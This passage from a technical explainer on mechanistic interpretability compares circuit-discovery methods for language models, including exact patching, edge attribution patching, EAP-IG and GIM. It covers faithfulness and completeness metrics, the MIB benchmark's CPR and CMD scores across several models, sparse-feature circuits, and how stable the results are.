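In the fully ablated model, every edge carries its corrupted value, so the model behaves exactly as it does on the corrupted prompt. In the IOI data of Hanna and colleagues, the corrupted prompt replaces the giver with a third person, which leaves the two original names about equally likely. The mean logit difference is 3.80 for the full model and 0.03 for the ablated one. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.25 has a faithfulness of (3.25 − 0.03)/(3.80 − 0.03) = 0.85. A score above 1 means the circuit shows the behaviour more strongly than the full model, which can happen when the circuit omits components that oppose the behaviour.

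The same faithfulness score can mean different things on different tasks. The last column below gives the faithfulness of a circuit whose metric is zero, meaning that it does not favor the right answer. The other figures are averages for GPT-2 small from Hanna and colleagues.

| Task | Example | Clean metric | Corrupted metric | Faithfulness when the metric is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
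| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 |
| Greater than | "… from the year 1741 to the year 17" | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.36 |
| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of" | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Category names | "diamonds, and other" | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.25 |

The gender bias task is the extreme case. Its corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man", which gives the model a much stronger preference in the opposite direction, so a circuit with no gender bias can still score 0.79. A circuit that scores 0.85 has a logit difference of only 0.27, less than a third of the full model's. On IOI, a circuit with the same score keeps most of the model's preference. It seems sensible to report the raw metric alongside the normalized score.

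### Faithful but incomplete

A faithful circuit can still leave out important parts of the model. If either of two heads is enough to produce the full logit difference, a circuit with only the first head has a faithfulness of 1, but it is misleading because it omits the second.

One way to check for omissions is to test everything outside the circuit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define completeness as the faithfulness score of this remainder, so the ideal value is 0. In the example, the remainder scores 1 because it contains the second head, which the circuit left out. The name is confusing because a high completeness score means the circuit is incomplete.

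Wang and colleagues used a more demanding test, of completeness, in their IOI study. They removed the same components from both the circuit and the full model, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. Hanna and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and that it isn't clear which components to remove. They did not test completeness, but they selected edges by absolute score partly to avoid leaving out harmful edges.

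### From matching known circuits to testing them

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which tests edges from the output backward and leaves an edge patched if this changes the output by less than a threshold. Later tests therefore run on a partly ablated model. If two heads are interchangeable, ACDC can discard the first because the second compensates, but it then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. Patching each head separately in the intact model would miss both.

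Syed and colleagues compared how well ACDC and edge attribution patching recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand. Edge attribution patching did better overall. But the test measures overlap with a known circuit, so it doesn't show whether the recovered circuit produces the behaviour, because a circuit can include nearly all the right components and still lack a connection that the behaviour depends on.

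Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can contain most of the components in a hand-made circuit and still be unfaithful. The smallest edge attribution circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task reached 51%. The hand-made circuits may also contain mistakes, so even perfect overlap with them wouldn't prove that a circuit is faithful.

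Overlap is just as unreliable for comparing tasks. A circuit for naming categories and a circuit for matching capitals to countries had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all distinct nodes in the two circuits). The category circuit had a relative faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it work on other tasks.

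### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small using exact patching, plain edge attribution patching, and EAP-IG with five points. They then built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges from each set of scores.

Exact patching was clearly best on IOI. Its circuits quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off around 0.6. This gap appeared only when the scores were based on the logit difference, not on KL divergence. On gender bias, exact patching had a smaller advantage, which disappeared above 500 edges.

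On the other four tasks, the main difference was between the two gradient methods. EAP-IG beat plain attribution by about 0.1 on small greater-than circuits and by at least 0.2 on capitals at every size. Exact patching was not clearly better than EAP-IG on either task. On category names, plain attribution recovered only half the behaviour with 2,000 edges, while a version of EAP-IG that used KL divergence recovered all of it. Neither set of exact scores did as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may perform well partly because it lacks heads that work against the behaviour.

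Plain attribution did worst on subject-verb agreement. With 100 or 200 edges, so many heads had no input that pruning removed the entire circuit, and its circuits remained completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. One cause was that it missed the edge from the token embedding to the first MLP layer, which the other methods ranked high. Missing an edge near the input can disable everything after it, even if the remaining scores are accurate. At 250 edges, the plain attribution circuit overlapped more with the exact patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was far less faithful.

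In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than plain attribution wherever the two differed noticeably. Hanna and colleagues did not run exact patching on these models because it takes too much computation, so the comparison between forward and backward scores comes from the smaller model.

### Is EAP-IG better because it is more accurate?

The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG succeeds because its scores come closer to the patch effects. Hanna and colleagues found that its scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with exact patching on every task, and that the correlation was always lower for plain attribution. But the two methods' errors were similar in average size, and plain attribution came closer to the exact ranking of all the edges. EAP-IG generally had more of the right edges only within about the top 50.

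Most of the 32,491 edges hardly matter, so a method can rank them badly without harming a small circuit. EAP-IG seems to do well at avoiding zero scores on a few important edges. In support of this, a simpler method that averages just two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt, gave circuits as faithful as those from EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

The saturated sigmoid from earlier suggests why two points are often enough. The true effect is −8.78. The gradient at the flat end gives an estimate of −0.20, while the average of the gradients at both ends gives −4.30. This is only about half the true effect, but it would put the edge near the top of the ranking instead of the bottom.

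### Why exact scores can give a worse circuit

Testing a circuit that keeps 2% of GPT-2 small's edges involves corrupting the other 31,800 or so together. Suppose corrupting each of those edges alone lowers the IOI logit difference by 0.0001. Each edge would look unimportant on its own, but if their effects add up, the total loss is about 3.2, or 84% of the gap between the full and ablated models.

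In practice the effects don't add up. Some cancel, and some edges matter only once others are removed. Exact patching misses such edges, as it missed the backup heads. EAP-IG may have an advantage here, because it takes the gradients on its shared path from runs in which the rest of the model is partly corrupted too. That state may be closer than the intact model to the one in which the circuit has to work, though the two aren't the same.

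If this explanation is right, a method could score single components less accurately and still find better circuits. GIM, which changes the backward pass to estimate joint effects, has the best results on the main benchmark for circuits, but it did worse than plain attribution patching when Zhang and Wang looked for the five heads with the largest patch effects. For IOI in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching found 87.6% of these heads on average and GIM found 74.8%. For factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 46.2% and 24.4%.

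### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* to compare methods on the same tasks. Its circuit track covers IOI, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions, and science questions from the easy and hard sets of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

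The benchmark tests circuits of many sizes instead of choosing one. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the edges, the two summary measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better. CPR uses signed scores, so the circuit includes helpful edges first and harmful ones last. A lower integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is better. CMD uses absolute scores and penalizes a circuit for performing better or worse than the full model.

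The table shows CPR. The second-order results come from Zhang and Wang, who apply their five-step correction to each edge separately. The other results come from Edin and colleagues.

| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | Second order, five steps | GIM | Exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
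| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.15 | 3.54 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.97 | 2.52 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC easy | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.94 | 2.36 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 0.85 | 2.08 | – | 2.54 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 0.55 | 0.99 | – | 1.09 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 1.00 | 1.05 | – | 1.65 | – |
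| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC easy | 0.80 | 1.04 | – | 1.39 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC hard | 0.82 | 0.98 | – | 1.65 | – |

Random scores get a CPR of about 0.27, since even a random circuit works once it includes nearly all the edges. Plain attribution does no better than random on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Exact patching has the best result on IOI in GPT-2 small, the task on which Hanna and colleagues also found it strongest. But EAP-IG and GIM do better than exact patching on both Qwen tasks, and exact patching only ties with plain attribution on multiple choice.

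As the second-order correction gets closer to the true patch effects, its circuits should get closer to those from exact patching. This roughly holds in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen2.5-0.5B the correction scores 1.76 and 1.33, while exact patching scores 1.21 and 0.85. Either the correction's remaining errors happen to help, or some detail differed between the two evaluations. A large difference in set-up seems unlikely, because the two papers report similar results for plain attribution on these tasks.

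### What a high CPR means

A perfectly faithful circuit has $f = 1$, so a method that found one at every size would get a CPR of 1. The table therefore doesn't rank methods by faithfulness. GIM's CPR of 3.54 on IOI in Gemma-2-2B means that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, show a normalized effect about three and a half times that of the full model. They must leave out many edges that normally suppress the behaviour. This is useful evidence that GIM can separate helpful edges from harmful ones, but such a circuit doesn't behave like the model.

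One method in the benchmark, uniform gradient sampling, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep while preserving the model's behaviour. Its CPR is 0.97, 0.98 and 1.17 on the three GPT-2 and Qwen tasks. It looks much worse than GIM on this measure, although one would expect a value near 1 from a method designed to match the model's behaviour.

CMD is closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness, and methods differ less on it. Edin and colleagues report that GIM does about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. They suggest that GIM's lead in CPR could come from getting the signs of edges right, since CMD ignores the signs.

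The choice of measure can even reverse the result. In the figures from Zhang and Wang, EAP-IG has a higher CPR than plain attribution on all three Gemma-2-2B tasks, but it has a worse CMD on all three:

| Gemma-2-2B task | CMD, edge attribution patching | CMD, EAP-IG | CMD, second order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Multiple choice | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| ARC easy | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

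On the GPT-2 and Qwen tasks, EAP-IG also has the better CMD. The second-order correction beats both methods on both measures in five of the six settings that Zhang and Wang tested, with IOI in Gemma as the exception. Making individual scores more accurate therefore tends to help when everything else stays the same, though other things matter too.

Both measures also average over all circuit sizes. If every size counts equally, circuits with fewer than 2% of the edges get only 2% of the weight. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits this small because a person can hope to understand them. For a researcher who wants a small circuit, the curve at that size is more useful than the total area.

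Combining circuit-finding methods can also improve results, as ensembles did in the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, an open competition based on the benchmark. One ensemble of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to keep has a CPR of 2.23 on IOI in GPT-2 small, and 1.88 and 1.22 on the two Qwen tasks, all better than EAP-IG alone.

### Circuits made of features

A circuit can consist of sparse autoencoder features instead of heads and MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) scores each feature with integrated gradients because there are far too many features to patch one by one.

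Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated this on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. They used three kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and their ablated baseline was the model with every feature set to its mean. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps, and more faithful when the circuits consisted of neurons.

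With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The features also did better on the completeness test. Removing a few of them badly damaged performance, while similar damage required removing hundreds of neurons.

However, an autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, and these circuits include the leftover error as nodes. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the circuits depend partly on information that no feature describes. The comparison shows that RelP can replace a slower gradient method, but it leaves out exact patching, so it doesn't show whether either method matches forward patching.

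### A task where edge attribution failed

*Failure by Interference*, the parentheses study, used exact patching of attention heads after edge attribution patching failed in preliminary tests. It tested seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on lines of code that need one to four closing parentheses.

All 22 circuits that exact patching found in the study reached a faithfulness of at least 0.90, but they ranged from very small to so large that they were hardly circuits. In CodeLlama-7b, five heads, each at a single position, were enough for three parentheses. GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 combinations of head and position for two parentheses, equivalent to all 1,200 of its heads at almost seven positions each.

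The example is a useful warning, but not a controlled comparison. The study gives no scores for the failed attempts. An edge method also has to find the right connections to and from the MLP layers, whereas the patching circuits included every MLP layer automatically. A fairer test would have used attribution patching to rank the same heads, with all the MLP layers kept.

The study also found that a faithful circuit isn't necessarily a good guide for changing a model. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten heads that directly promote the right token raised accuracy on four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. When the researchers also amplified five heads from the patching results that act at earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4%, even though those heads may be necessary for the task.

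### How stable is the result?

A faithfulness score depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Hanna and colleagues used values from corrupted prompts and expected mean ablation to give similar results. But in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that apparently minor changes to the ablation can change the scores a great deal. They conclude that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

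The choice of corrupted prompts can change a circuit's faithfulness score even if its logit difference stays the same. Suppose an IOI circuit has a logit difference of 2.3 and the full model has 3.8. If the corrupted prompts use a third name, the ablated model has a logit difference near 0 and the circuit's faithfulness is about 0.6. If they swap the two names instead, the ablated model's logit difference is about −3.8 and the faithfulness is about 0.8. In a real test, the circuit's logit difference would change too, because the edges outside it would carry different information.

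Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026) treat circuit finding as a statistical estimate in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, and find that the circuits from EAP-IG are unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change. Two circuits with similar faithfulness may therefore share fewer edges than expected, so it is risky to base an explanation on any particular edge.

Because of this instability, small gaps between methods may mean little, such as the one between exact patching (2.30) and GIM (2.24) on IOI in GPT-2 small. The gap between plain attribution (0.26) and GIM (2.02) in Qwen2.5-0.5B is much less likely to be due to chance.

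Researchers can choose a scoring method by testing the circuits it produces. A sensible test is to build circuits of the intended size from two or three kinds of score and compare them on prompts not used for scoring, using more than one type of ablation. Repeating the search on different samples of prompts shows which edges appear consistently.
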